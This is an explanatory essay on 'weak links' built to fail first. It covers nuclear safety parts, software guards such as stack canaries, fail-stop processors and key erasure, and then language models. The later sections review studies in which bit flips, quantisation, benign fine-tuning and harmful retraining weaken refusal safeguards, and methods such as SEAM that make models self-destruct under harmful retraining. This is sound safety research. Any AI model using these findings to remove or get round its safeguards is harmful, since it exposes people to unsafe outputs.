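2. Each part has a known threshold. Engineers have measured the level at which it fails, or can derive it from the properties of its material.
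3. The margin is wider than the variation. The strongest, slowest copy of the sacrificial part still fails before the weakest, fastest copy of the part it protects.
4. The failure cannot undo itself. The sacrificial part does not start working again while the danger remains.
5. There is no path around the sacrificial part. The stress cannot bypass it, and neither can whatever the part is meant to stop.

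A weak link in a fire can meet all five conditions if it heats up with the strong link and nothing else can power the detonators. In a crash, it may not meet the first condition. Building frames don't meet the third, because 1.2 is well below four, and the building code compensates by requiring columns that can yield safely.

The fourth matters even for a household heater. Some heaters have a thermostat that cuts the power when they overheat and restores it when they cool, so a persistent fault can overheat them repeatedly. Others have a one-shot fuse link that someone must replace. Gene Kisner, a retired heating contractor quoted by ACHR News, compared self-resetting thermostats without a reliable backup to "hidden ticking time bombs". Circuit breakers have a milder version of this problem, since a person can reset one without finding the fault.

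Engineers can check the first four conditions by measurement, but the fifth requires them to show that something does *not* exist. They can inspect a pipe for a closed valve or a shaft for rust and still miss a route they did not think of. The fifth condition must also hold throughout the system's life, even though people who later add a wall or fit a thicker pin may not know the order in which parts are meant to fail.

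Even together, the five conditions cover only a pair of parts under a stress that engineers have identified. Sakharov warns that safety cannot generally be reduced to separate limits on a few quantities, because it also depends on a system's history, the links between its parts and the actions of its operators. In a large installation, every reading can be within its limit while the combination is dangerous.

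## Can ordinary software contain a part that is sure to fail first?

A program is a list of instructions stored as bits, so it has no melting point and does not wear out. Its copies are identical, so they lack the small manufacturing differences that make a PLOAS calculation necessary. Programmers can still make one thing fail before another. The closest equivalents to a weak link are a guard value in memory, a processor that halts before it can pass on a wrong result, and a sealed device that erases its own keys.

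### Why code has no weakest part

In a weapon, heat reaches both the weak link and the strong link, and the weak link fails first. Heat and radiation also reach the chip that runs a program, but the transistors that hold a safety check are much the same as those that hold the function it guards. *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026) assumes that charged particles flip bits evenly among logic gates of the same size on a chip. The check and the function may then be exposed to the same stress, but neither has a lower threshold for failure.

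According to Williams, an engineer at Sandia, a processor may reset or halt when a flipped bit corrupts an instruction. It may also detect that the instruction is invalid and switch to error-handling code, or carry out the corrupted instruction if it happens to be a different valid one. This last outcome is the dangerous one, because a corrupted address can send the processor straight into code that nobody has authorised, bypassing every check in front of it. Williams considers it impractical to simulate all such jumps, since the result depends on the values the processor held at that moment. The behaviour of a burning circuit board is even harder to predict.

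Testing helps less with software than with materials. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes this to software's lack of continuity, the property that lets engineers draw wide conclusions about a physical object from a few tests. If a capacitor survives at 200 °C and has failed by 300 °C, it failed somewhere in between, but a program that handles the inputs 200 and 300 correctly may still crash on 250.

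Two programs that do the same job can also respond differently to the same fault. *Reasoning with failures* (Jahanian and McIver, 2020) compares two programs that read two pressure sensors and close a gas valve when the pressure is too high. One closes the valve if the average of the readings exceeds a limit. The other closes it if either reading exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 bar, the true pressure is 120, and one sensor is stuck at 60. The average is 90, so the first program leaves the valve open, while the second closes it.

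Sandia researchers measured how far errors spread in *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls* (Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, 2017). They generated random networks of 20 logic elements, kept those that added two one-bit numbers correctly, and introduced errors into one percent of the bits. On average, 0.10 output bits were wrong in a network whose elements averaged 1.5 inputs each, compared with 0.73 in a network averaging 2.5. An exhaustive check showed that a single error at any of the 20 time steps could corrupt the more connected network's answer, but only errors in the last five steps could corrupt the other's. *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World* (Mayo, 2017) describes typical digital designs as chaotic, like the more connected network. Designers can limit how errors spread, but only through deliberate effort.

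In principle, designers could also make one part more likely to be hit by a bit flip. The output stage could require a code word that the program computes each time as a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of a block of a million bits (125 kilobytes). One flipped bit anywhere in the block would produce the wrong word. The single bit that blocks the output would flip before any bit in the block only about once in a million cases, though this figure holds only for isolated, evenly scattered flips. The block would therefore act like a weak link with a low melting point, but a restart would undo its failure by loading a fresh copy.

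### A guard value on the stack

When a program calls a function, it sets aside memory for the function's data and for the *return address*, the place in the program where the processor should continue afterwards. If the function copies too much data into this memory, the excess can overwrite the return address and send the processor somewhere else. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) described a change to a common compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. The modified compiler puts a guard value, called a *canary*, between the data and the return address. Before the function returns, the program checks the canary and stops if it has changed.

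A simple layout on a 64-bit computer might look like this:

| Byte positions | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–63 | Buffer for incoming data |
| 64–71 | Canary |
| 72–79 | Other saved data |
| 80–87 | Return address |

An overrun that starts in the buffer and leaves no gaps must write at least 81 bytes to reach the return address, so it overwrites all eight bytes of the canary first. The compiler fixes these positions, so the order of the two parts and the margin between them are the same in every copy of the program.

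The overwrite goes unnoticed only if the new bytes happen to match the old canary. If the program chose all 64 bits at random, the chance is

$$2^{-64}\approx 5\times10^{-20}.$$

Many systems fix one of the eight bytes at zero, which leaves 56 random bits and about a $1.4\times10^{-17}$ chance of a match. The check is weakest against overruns too short to reach the data it protects. An overrun that spills only two bytes into a fully random canary matches it once in 65,536 cases, but it stops 14 bytes short of the return address.

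These odds hold for a particular *fault model*, the set of faults that a guarantee covers. Here the fault is a single gapless write that starts below the canary and whose contents do not depend on the canary's value. The guarantee also assumes that the check runs correctly. It does not cover a bit flipped by radiation or a write that lands directly on the return address.

A damaged canary has no effect until the program checks it, which happens only when the function is about to return. By then, the function may already have used damaged data. In Brewer's terms the protection is active, whereas a melted capacitor protects without being checked.

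Stopping the program is also easy to undo. Cowan and colleagues write that protected programs "enter a fail-safe state" instead of giving an attacker control, but many computers automatically restart a service that has stopped. The new copy has an intact canary and the same programming error. The computer is then like the household heater whose thermostat restores the power after each overheating.

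### A processor that halts before it errs

In *Fail-Stop Processors*, Schlichting and Schneider (1983) proposed a different kind of order, in which a *fail-stop processor* halts in response to any internal failure before its effects become visible outside. Real processors do not behave like this, so Schlichting and Schneider looked for ways to build ones that do "with high probability".

Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, gave a detailed construction in 1984. To withstand up to $k$ failures, the same program runs on $k+1$ processors, and another $2k+1$ processors each store a copy of its results. For $k=1$, that makes two program processors and three storage processors. (Schneider's text gives the total as $3k+1$, but the two numbers add up to $3k+2$.)

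The program can affect the outside world only through storage. When the program produces a result, both program processors send it to all three storage processors, which accept it only if the two versions are identical. If a version is missing or the two differ, the storage processors record a failure and signal both program processors to halt. Other machines read from the storage processors and take the majority value, so one faulty storage processor cannot give them a wrong result.

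This forces the halt to come before the wrong result, provided that messages arrive uncorrupted and from identifiable senders, the processors' clocks agree closely, and no more than $k$ processors fail. Schneider explains that a perfect fail-stop processor is impossible, because any finite amount of hardware can suffer enough failures to disable all its error detection.

The processors must also fail independently. If each of the five fails once in a thousand missions, two or more will fail together in about one mission in 100,000. A power surge that damages two of them once in 10,000 missions would make such failures about ten times more common.

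Copying the program onto more processors does not help if the program is wrong, because every copy will produce the same wrong result. Nuclear power plants face this problem when they replace analogue controls with redundant digital ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, report that the industry has no agreed method for modelling the reliability of such software. Under industry guidance from 2021, analysts instead assume that the whole system fails with a probability of one and calculate how much this increases the risk to the plant.

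The halt is also meant to be temporary. Another processor reads the stored results and takes over the task. The halted processors run diagnostic tests, and those that pass go back into service. This makes sense for an airliner or a bank, where the job has to continue, but a weak link is meant to stop the job permanently.

### What Sandia does with software

Sandia has looked for software that fails safely in devices with dangerous functions. In *Secure Embedded System Design Methodologies for Military Cryptographic Systems*, McGovney (2016) starts with two processors and a hardware comparator that blocks any output they disagree on. He adds to this design to handle cases where both processors make the same mistake.

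Each processor stores the output command scrambled in a different way, and both need the same word from outside to recover it. In McGovney's example, the command is the 16-bit value 0001, written in base 16. One processor stores 72FE and the other stores F770. From the right word, the first computes the hash 72FF and the second computes F771. Each then compares its hash with its stored value bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Both get 0001, and the comparator lets the command through.

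If a fault makes both processors send their output without the word, they send different values. The comparator then raises an alarm and locks the system. Two unrelated 16-bit values match by chance once in 65,536 cases, and two 32-bit values about once in four billion. A programming error common to both processors therefore no longer defeats the comparison, at least until the correct word arrives.

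Williams's method, called *command interleaving*, also relies on outside information. It is for operations that must happen at most once and only with human authorisation, such as opening a space station's outer airlock door. The hardware that performs the operation starts out unable to accept any settings. The software can prepare it only in stages, using data from three separate messages: a human authorisation, sensor readings showing that conditions are right, and a final command. The device never stores the codes it needs, so a processor that jumps ahead to the last instruction has nothing valid to send.

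Williams claims that the design withstands two independent faults, provided the software can still run. A third fault or a cyberattack is beyond its scope.

Both designs resemble a strong link more than a weak link. The outside word and the three messages serve the same purpose as the unique signal. McGovney's lock disables the system, but he does not say whether anyone can unlock it, and nothing in Williams's design has to break. Sandia's engineers have applied isolation and incompatibility to software much more fully than irreversible inoperability.

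### Keys that a sealed device erases

A *cryptographic module* is a device or program that stores secret keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. Some hardware modules erase their keys if anyone opens the case. The American standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels and takes its requirements from the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. ISO/IEC has since published a newer edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025).

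The environmental requirements cover temperature and voltage and begin at Level 3, where a manufacturer may choose between *environmental failure protection* and *environmental failure testing*. Protection means circuits in the module detect when temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, and the module must then shut down or immediately erase its unprotected keys. Testing means a laboratory pushes the module outside that range to check that its security holds. Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* lists the protective circuits among the requirements added at Level 4. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* adds that a Level 4 module must erase all sensitive data immediately upon any attempted breach.

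Only erasing the keys resembles a weak link, because a module that shuts down when it overheats still has its keys when it cools. Such a module could meet the environmental requirement without any permanent loss. According to SecureW2, the modules that protect the keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that certify websites' identities, commonly have Level 3 validation. Level 4 is almost entirely for defence, intelligence and high-value finance.

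A manufacturer can detect a break-in by wrapping the module in a fine wire mesh, which a drill has to cut before it reaches the memory. Like the canary, the mesh lies between the attacker and what it protects, and it works whatever program the module is running. The response is still active, because it needs a sensor, a circuit and a source of power. Designers can make it partly passive by keeping the key in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. Cold slows that loss, so such a module needs a minimum temperature limit as well as a maximum one.

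Erasing a key is harder to undo than halting a program, because guessing a lost 256-bit key would mean searching about $10^{77}$ possibilities. But anyone with a backup can restore the key, and many owners keep one because a module that erases its keys too readily destroys access to everything those keys protect. The always/never problem also applies to erasure. Williams includes destroying the encryption key in a crashed police drone among the operations that must not happen early.

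| | Canary | Fail-stop processor | Key erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order rests on | Memory layout | Redundancy and voting | A physical barrier, sensors and power |
| It can fail if | The write has gaps or starts elsewhere | More than $k$ processors fail, or all share an error | The sensor or erasing circuit fails first |
| Someone can undo it by | Restarting the program | Reusing the processors | Restoring a backup key |

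Software alone cannot provide what the last column describes. NIST's *FIPS 140-3, Revised DRAFT Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009) limited software modules to Level 2, and the final standard's environmental requirements begin at a higher level.

### Is an order within a fault model enough?

People who think software can guarantee a failure order can point out that hardware guarantees also depend on a fault model. Each PLOAS figure, for example, is calculated for a specified fire. Within its fault model, software can do better than hardware. Armstrong and colleagues note that digital systems have no error bars, and the canary's position is indeed exact.

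Sandia's researchers have also tried to cover accidents without listing them one by one. They add the effects of fire, radiation or impact to a mathematical model of the device as extra behaviour. For instance, a logic gate may give either answer, or a broken sensor may send random readings. Software then checks whether a safety requirement holds whatever the damaged parts do. *Leveraging abstraction to establish out-of-nominal safety properties* (Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette) applies this method to bit flips, when a system need not work correctly but may still have to fail safely. *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls* (Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues) proposes it for the digital controls of nuclear weapons, because testing can show that a control works without ruling out failure.

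It suits such controls because they are fairly simple. Most software is much larger. Sandia National Laboratories' *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) warns that the tools to understand the software behind vital government missions do not exist. *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) described a seven-year, $45 million Sandia research programme in this area.

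The opposing view is that only the physical cases should be compared to a weak link. Mayo acknowledges that a proof is valid only within its model of the system, which may leave out real weaknesses such as vulnerability to physical attack. Widening the model does not solve this, because if every gate may produce any output, the dangerous output is possible and no proof can exclude it. A proof therefore has to assume that some part still works, and in a fire only evidence about the hardware can support that assumption.

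This argument is stronger when the accident can damage the computer itself. A capacitor melts even in a fire nobody foresaw, but a canary or a voting scheme protects nothing once the processors have stopped following instructions. For programming errors and isolated hardware faults, the first view is right, and software can fix the order of two events more exactly than a factory can control a melting temperature. But fixing the order does not make the result permanent, so a designer still needs something physical, such as a tiny fuse on the chip that a current burns out.

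Encryption is one way to deal with copying. An owner can store a program only in encrypted form and keep the sole copy of its key in a tamper-responding module. Erasing the key makes every encrypted copy useless at once. But the computer must decrypt the program to run it, so the loss is permanent only if nobody has saved a decrypted version.

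## When a trained model is damaged or strained, what fails first?

A trained model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, consists mainly of numbers called *weights*. Even a small language model has billions of them. To produce each *token*, usually a word or part of a word, the computer does multiplications and additions with nearly all the weights, though some designs use only a fraction at a time. Training adjusts the weights together, in small steps, until the output improves. Nobody assigns one group of weights to arithmetic and another to refusing dangerous requests.

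It is hard to assign an order of failure to a trained model because it has no separate part for each function. A weapon designer can make the capacitor from a material that melts early. A model's *safeguards* are trained behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request or *abstaining* (declining to answer when an answer would be unreliable), and they come from the same weights as its useful abilities.

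A model would behave as if it had a weak link only if its useful abilities failed before its safeguards, leaving it useless but still refusing what it should. People can also weaken safeguards deliberately, but accidents are a closer parallel to a fire. Researchers have tested what happens when hardware errors flip bits, when inputs differ from the training data, and when developers compress a model or train it further.

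### Flipped bits

The effect of a flipped bit depends on the bit's position. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for a number's sign, five for its exponent (which sets its rough size), and ten for its finer digits. If a weight is 0.02, flipping the last of those ten bits changes it by about 0.000015. Flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies it by $2^{16}$, or 65,536, making it about 1,311.

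Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit at a time in three language models of about 4 to 9 billion weights. Average accuracy across the three fell by at most about four percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and five on tasks such as writing code. On yes-or-no questions, one model scored 63 percent when the top exponent bit flipped and at least 80 percent when any other bit did. A model calculates in layers, and later layers partly correct a disturbed value, so faults in the last three or four did the most harm.

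Accuracy does not show whether a user would notice the fault. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faults that leave the output unchanged, faults that crash the program, and faults that change the output without warning. Engineers call this last effect *silent data corruption*. A crash is safer than silent corruption because the program stops and nobody acts on a wrong answer.

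For *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (2025), Sun, Coalson and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults. For two models, they classed wrong answers to school mathematics problems as either distorted, with repeated or meaningless tokens, or subtly wrong. Most were subtly wrong, except when memory faults struck Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, a plus sign became a minus partway through the working, and the model continued to a fluent but wrong result.

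Qwen2.5-7B gave distorted output in about one percent of runs after a fault in a calculation, and in 13 percent after two bits flipped in a stored weight. A damaged weight does more harm because the model uses it again for every token. The faults probably didn't cause all of the subtly wrong answers, since Sun and colleagues compared each answer with the correct one, and an undamaged model also makes mistakes.

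*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how models' failures change as the fraction of flipped bits rises from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand. On competition mathematics, the wrong answers at the lowest rates were mostly coherent text with faulty reasoning. At higher rates, the models also began to mix languages or stop before finishing, and at the highest rates they produced mostly meaningless tokens. On code generation, faulty logic dominated up to one flipped bit in a billion. Above that rate, every corrupted output consisted of malformed tokens, with no middle stage.

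The start of this sequence is less certain than the end. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits. At one flip per billion bits, about 128 bits flip, but at one per trillion, most runs have no flipped bits. Many of the wrong answers at the lowest rate must therefore be the models' ordinary mistakes, unless the researchers excluded those.

Wen and colleagues found that some larger models began to fail at lower error rates, while Sun and colleagues found no clear effect of size in models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The results may differ because a larger model suffers more flips at a fixed error rate, but Sun and colleagues injected only one fault per run, whatever the model's size.

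In these tests, sound reasoning usually failed before fluent writing did, so a damaged model can give wrong answers while still writing fluently. A heavily damaged model, like a weapon after a long fire, no longer works, so it can't help anyone even if its refusals have failed. The danger lies in moderate damage, and these experiments don't show how that affects refusals because they measured only accuracy and text quality. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) argues that hardware faults and other generic disturbances may be enough to weaken safeguards. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether safeguards fail before capabilities do.

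Separate checks can catch some of this damage early. Huang and colleagues had a model generate its first token twice and compared the results. The check caught 82 percent of the faults that reduced accuracy, and added about three percent to the wait for the first token. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a detector that missed very few single-bit flips. The flips it missed were mostly in the least significant bits and did not meaningfully change *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

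As with a canary, a program can halt the model when such a check fails, and reloading the weights undoes the halt. The surrounding software, rather than the weights, then determines what fails first.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An undamaged model can fail when its inputs differ from those it was trained on, which is called *distribution shift*. Developers would like the model to abstain before its accuracy drops. They can also add an *out-of-distribution detector*, which scores how unusual an input is and blocks the answer when the score passes a limit.

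A model can keep answering at low confidence even without a shift. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined when Gemma 27B, a Google model, chose not to answer in 1,000 trials. The model abstained more often when its *confidence*, the probability it gave to its chosen answer, was lower. But it generally kept answering until confidence fell below 38.6 percent. If those probabilities are accurate, answers just above that threshold are wrong about 61 percent of the time. The experimenters also told the model what threshold to use. It adjusted its behavior, but a one-point increase in the threshold affected its decision to abstain more than a one-point increase in its confidence.

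Knowing when to abstain is harder for a model after its environment shifts, because its confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested rules for when a model should decline to answer, meant to keep the error rate among answered cases below ten percent. It ran 27 tests on each of two models, combining nine shifted environments with three training runs. With a rule based on the model's uncertainty, the error rate exceeded the limit in five tests of the first model and three of the second. With a more elaborate monitor, it exceeded the limit in four tests of the first and six of the second.

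The rules allowed a one-in-ten chance of breaking the limit, so about three failures in 27 would be unremarkable, but there were six. These failures don't show up in the average error rates, which were well within the limit at between five and just over six percent. The models also abstained often, answering on average between 33 and 60 percent of cases, depending on the model and the rule. This is a form of the always/never problem, because the safeguard achieves much of its safety by not answering.

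Another weakness of an out-of-distribution detector is that an unusual input is not always a difficult one. Suppose a model calculates drug doses from patients' records. The detector may flag a harmless record because its typeface is odd, and miss a normal-looking one that leads to a dangerous dose because it gives weight in pounds instead of kilograms. In the terms used for fuses and beams, the input does not put a shared stress on the detector and the model's accuracy, so giving the detector a lower limit cannot guarantee that it trips before the model makes an error.

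### Smaller copies of the same model

Developers often compress a model to run on a laptop or phone. *Quantisation* does this by storing each weight in fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can take only sixteen values, so rounding changes nearly every weight a little.

Storing a model's weights as small whole numbers protects its abilities against flipped bits. Sun and colleagues found that 4-bit and 8-bit copies kept almost all their accuracy after memory faults, because a flip cannot turn a small whole number into an enormous one. In the 16-bit format they used for comparison, a single flip can turn 0.5 into about $1.7\times10^{38}$.

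The rounding itself, however, can change what a model refuses. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised copies of six models, none larger than about seven billion weights, with less compressed versions. In nine copies, text quality improved or fell by no more than two points, while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. A tenth copy nearly met these criteria. The table shows four of the nine. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample data to decide how to round the weights.

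| Model and method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

In these copies, a safeguard failed while measured quality survived, the opposite of what a weak link requires. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers, which did not change the verdict on any of the ten copies. The quality measure, which scores how closely a model's text resembles a reference answer, is less convincing. It rose eight points after a loss of precision, which suggests that it is a poor guide to ability. The other 35 copies did not show the pattern, and two copies of a Qwen model lost quality and refusal together.

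*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantisation can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found changes in both directions. It used 8-bit copies as a control because individual replies are unstable. An 8-bit copy that predicted text as well as the original still got a different verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but the overall rate barely changed.

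With 4-bit copies, two models shifted:

- Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a test where the reply had already begun to comply. The original went on to harmful content in 18.0 percent of cases and the 4-bit copy in 24.2 percent. Human labels put the increase at 19 points, with a wide margin of 6 to 33, but Kaya was the only labeller.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied less often with prompts designed to get round refusals, 34.8 percent of the time compared with 45.0 for the original. It had not become better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

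The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have done the same. Write $W$ for the original weights and $E$ for the rounding error, so that the 4-bit copy is $W+E$. Kaya built models with weights

$$W+aE$$

for several values of $a$. A value of $-1$ reverses the error, and values of ½ and 2 halve and double it. Kaya also replaced $E$ with shuffled or random errors of equal size.

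The change in behaviour grew almost in proportion to $a$, and its estimated direction reversed when $a$ was negative. The shuffled and random errors moved Llama-3.2-3B by up to seven points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. These random errors are better evidence than the bit-flip studies of how accidental damage affects refusal, although they change many weights slightly, whereas a flipped bit can make one weight enormous. They suggest that such damage has no consistent direction, so an engineer could not know in advance whether it would weaken a safeguard.

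The half-size error gives the most direct evidence of what fails first. It raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity by only about half a percent, which Kaya thinks an ordinary check would probably miss, yet the model's compliance rate had already fallen by 5.8 points. Its refusal behaviour changed before its general ability measurably did, although in this case the model refused more often.

The two studies got different results for one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each cut refusal by more than 20 points. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ and slightly less compliance with GPTQ. The studies used different prompts and copies made with different software, so each copy had its own rounding error. A test of one copy is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both have the same name and number of bits. An engineer can't predict when refusal will fail in these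 copies, because they share no property comparable to the melting temperature shared by capacitors of one type.

Studies of the models' internals have not found such a property so far. Earlier research traced refusal largely to a single direction in a model's internal activity, which is a pattern across many numbers. Kadadekar found that this direction hardly changed in any of the quantised copies tested, including those that had stopped refusing. Neurons associated with safety took on about 1.4 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true of harmless copies as well as dangerous ones, so it did not predict which would fail.

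### Further training on harmless data

Developers *fine-tune* a finished model by training it further on examples of a particular task. This can make the model better at that task but weaken its safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier findings that even harmless, general-purpose training data partly removes these safeguards.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B lost a substantial part of their safety after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics problems, though less than after training on harmful examples. A modified procedure that protected the internal patterns behind refusal preserved much more of that safety and still produced competitive mathematics scores, so the models could learn the task without losing as much safety.

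*DataShield* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's internal activity still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model had become more inclined to comply. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism on the output side that produces refusal. This would also explain why developers can recover the lost safety.

The effects of fine-tuning vary between models and tasks, and it can raise some ability scores or reduce needless refusals, according to *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026). Models whose safety training used DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, remained the hardest to misuse in most settings, although some became much easier to misuse after fine-tuning. There is evidence of a real risk that safeguards fail while ability holds or improves, but not that they always do.

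### Order and end states

Most of these studies compare a model before and after a change, so they often cannot show what failed first. We cannot tell whether the two Qwen copies that lost both quality and refusal lost one before the other, just as we could not tell which link in a weapon failed first if we found both burned after a fire.

A direct test would increase the damage in steps and measure the model's ability and safeguards at each step. For a given pattern of damage, let $d_A$ be the amount at which the model stops being useful, and $d_S$ the amount at which its safeguards stop working adequately. If $d_S<d_A$, the safeguards fail first, which is the wrong order. The counterpart of PLOAS would be the share of damage patterns that produce this order, and none of these studies estimates it.

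Some studies partly test whether refusal or ability fails first. Wen and colleagues increased the damage in steps but measured only ability. Kadadekar measured both refusal and ability at successive levels of one family of compression formats. At eight, six, five and four bits, no copy lost ten points of refusal while its quality held. At three or two bits, one copy each of Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 14 points of refusal while quality stayed within about two points of the original or rose. By those thresholds, refusal failed first in three of the six models. Kaya also measured both, but in only two models and with only three sizes of the real error and its reversal. In one of the models, the safeguard became stricter as the damage grew, so $d_S$ may not exist for that pattern.

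Researchers have one advantage over weapon engineers because they can copy a model exactly and damage the copies in thousands of ways. They would still have to decide which patterns of damage to include and how likely each is, and a low estimate of the risk would apply only to those patterns.

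## Can a model be trained to become useless before its safeguards give way?

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose weights the developer has published, and train it further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. This harmful retraining usually removes the model's refusals but leaves its abilities intact, so the safeguards fail first, which is the wrong order. Several research groups have tried to reverse the order by training models so that harmful retraining also ruins their general ability, leaving anyone who strips out the safeguards with a model that writes nonsense.

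Of all the work on trained models, this comes closest to a weak link. An important difference is that a nuclear weak link, such as a capacitor that fails in a fire, protects against accidents, while this is meant to stop a person. Someone who wants a harmful model can keep trying until something works.

### From a blocked task to a ruined model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Self-Destructing Models*. They expected the weights of capable models to become public eventually, whatever rules their developers set, so they wanted a last layer of protection inside the weights themselves. Llama's weights, for instance, leaked online even though Meta gave the model only to approved applicants.

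The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The researchers wanted it to learn a person's profession from a short biography while remaining unable to learn the person's gender. During training, the computer repeatedly simulated an adversary who retrained the model on gender for up to 16 steps, then adjusted the starting weights to make this retraining less effective. The researchers then tried to retrain the model on gender themselves, making 50 attempts with different settings and up to 1,000 steps each. The protected model learned gender no better than a model with random weights, and it could still identify professions.

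This model keeps its abilities and fails to learn one new task. It doesn't destroy itself, despite the name, so it resembles a barrier more than a weak link. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied the same approach to much larger models with a method called TAR, and described TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks its developers considered.

A barrier against harmful use is limited because it leaves the model's underlying abilities intact. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two methods meant to erase harmful knowledge from a model. Both slowed harmful retraining at first, but within a few hundred steps the protected models had caught up with an unprotected one. The researchers attribute this to the models' general ability to learn, which the erasure had left intact. They concluded that a protection should attack that general ability,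 and two other groups published methods with the same aim in 2025.

### How one method sets the trap

SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), is the most fully described of the three. It relies on how training changes a model's weights. A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model predicts the text it is supposed to produce. The *gradient* of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights the opposite way.

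Write $g_a$ for the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ for the gradient on ordinary, harmless ones. One small step of harmful retraining, of size $\eta$, changes the weights by $-\eta g_a$. The loss on harmless examples then changes by roughly

$$-\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b=-\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the step also makes the model slightly better at harmless work. If they point in opposing directions, the cosine is negative and the same step makes it worse.

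A toy model with two weights shows the effect. Let $g_a=(1,0)$ and $g_b=(-0.6,\,0.8)$, whose cosine is $-0.6$. A harmful step of size 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by 0.06. A harmless step of the same size lowers the harmless loss by 0.1 and raises the harmful loss by 0.06, so ordinary users should be able to retrain the model safely.

SEAM prepares a model by minimising three losses together:

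$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ul}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{up}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{sd}}.$$

1. The self-destructive loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{sd}}$, is the cosine itself. Minimising it turns the two gradients against each other.
2. The unlearning loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{ul}}$, makes the model worse at producing harmful answers. An attacker then needs more steps to bring them back, and each extra step does more damage.
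3. The utility loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{up}}$, trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also steadies the model against the unlearning.

Wang and colleagues removed each loss in turn. Without the self-destructive loss, harmful retraining barely reduced the model's general ability. Without the unlearning loss, retraining did less damage than it did with all the losses in place. Without the utility loss, the model did little better than guessing even before it was attacked.

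The formula for the harmless loss describes one small step from the weights the developer released. After many steps the weights have changed, and both gradients may have changed too. The formula does not guarantee that they still oppose each other, so experiments are needed to test whether the trap holds throughout retraining.

### Ability and harmfulness after retraining

Wang and colleagues retrained a protected and an unprotected copy of Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. They varied the *learning rate* over a tenfold range; this rate sets how much the weights change at each step. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's score from 0 to 100, and ability is the average score on four standard tests, on which random guessing would score about 25.

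| Learning rate | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: ability | Protected: harmfulness | Protected: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Lowest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 times | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 times | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 times | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 times | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The protected model failed in the order a weak link needs, losing its ability while its harmfulness was still near the starting level. The unprotected model became harmful and stayed capable. Retraining on harmless tasks did not make the protected model lose its ability. After such training, it scored 94.4 on a test of judging sentiment, against 94.0 for the unprotected model, and 17.3 on school mathematics, against 18.8.

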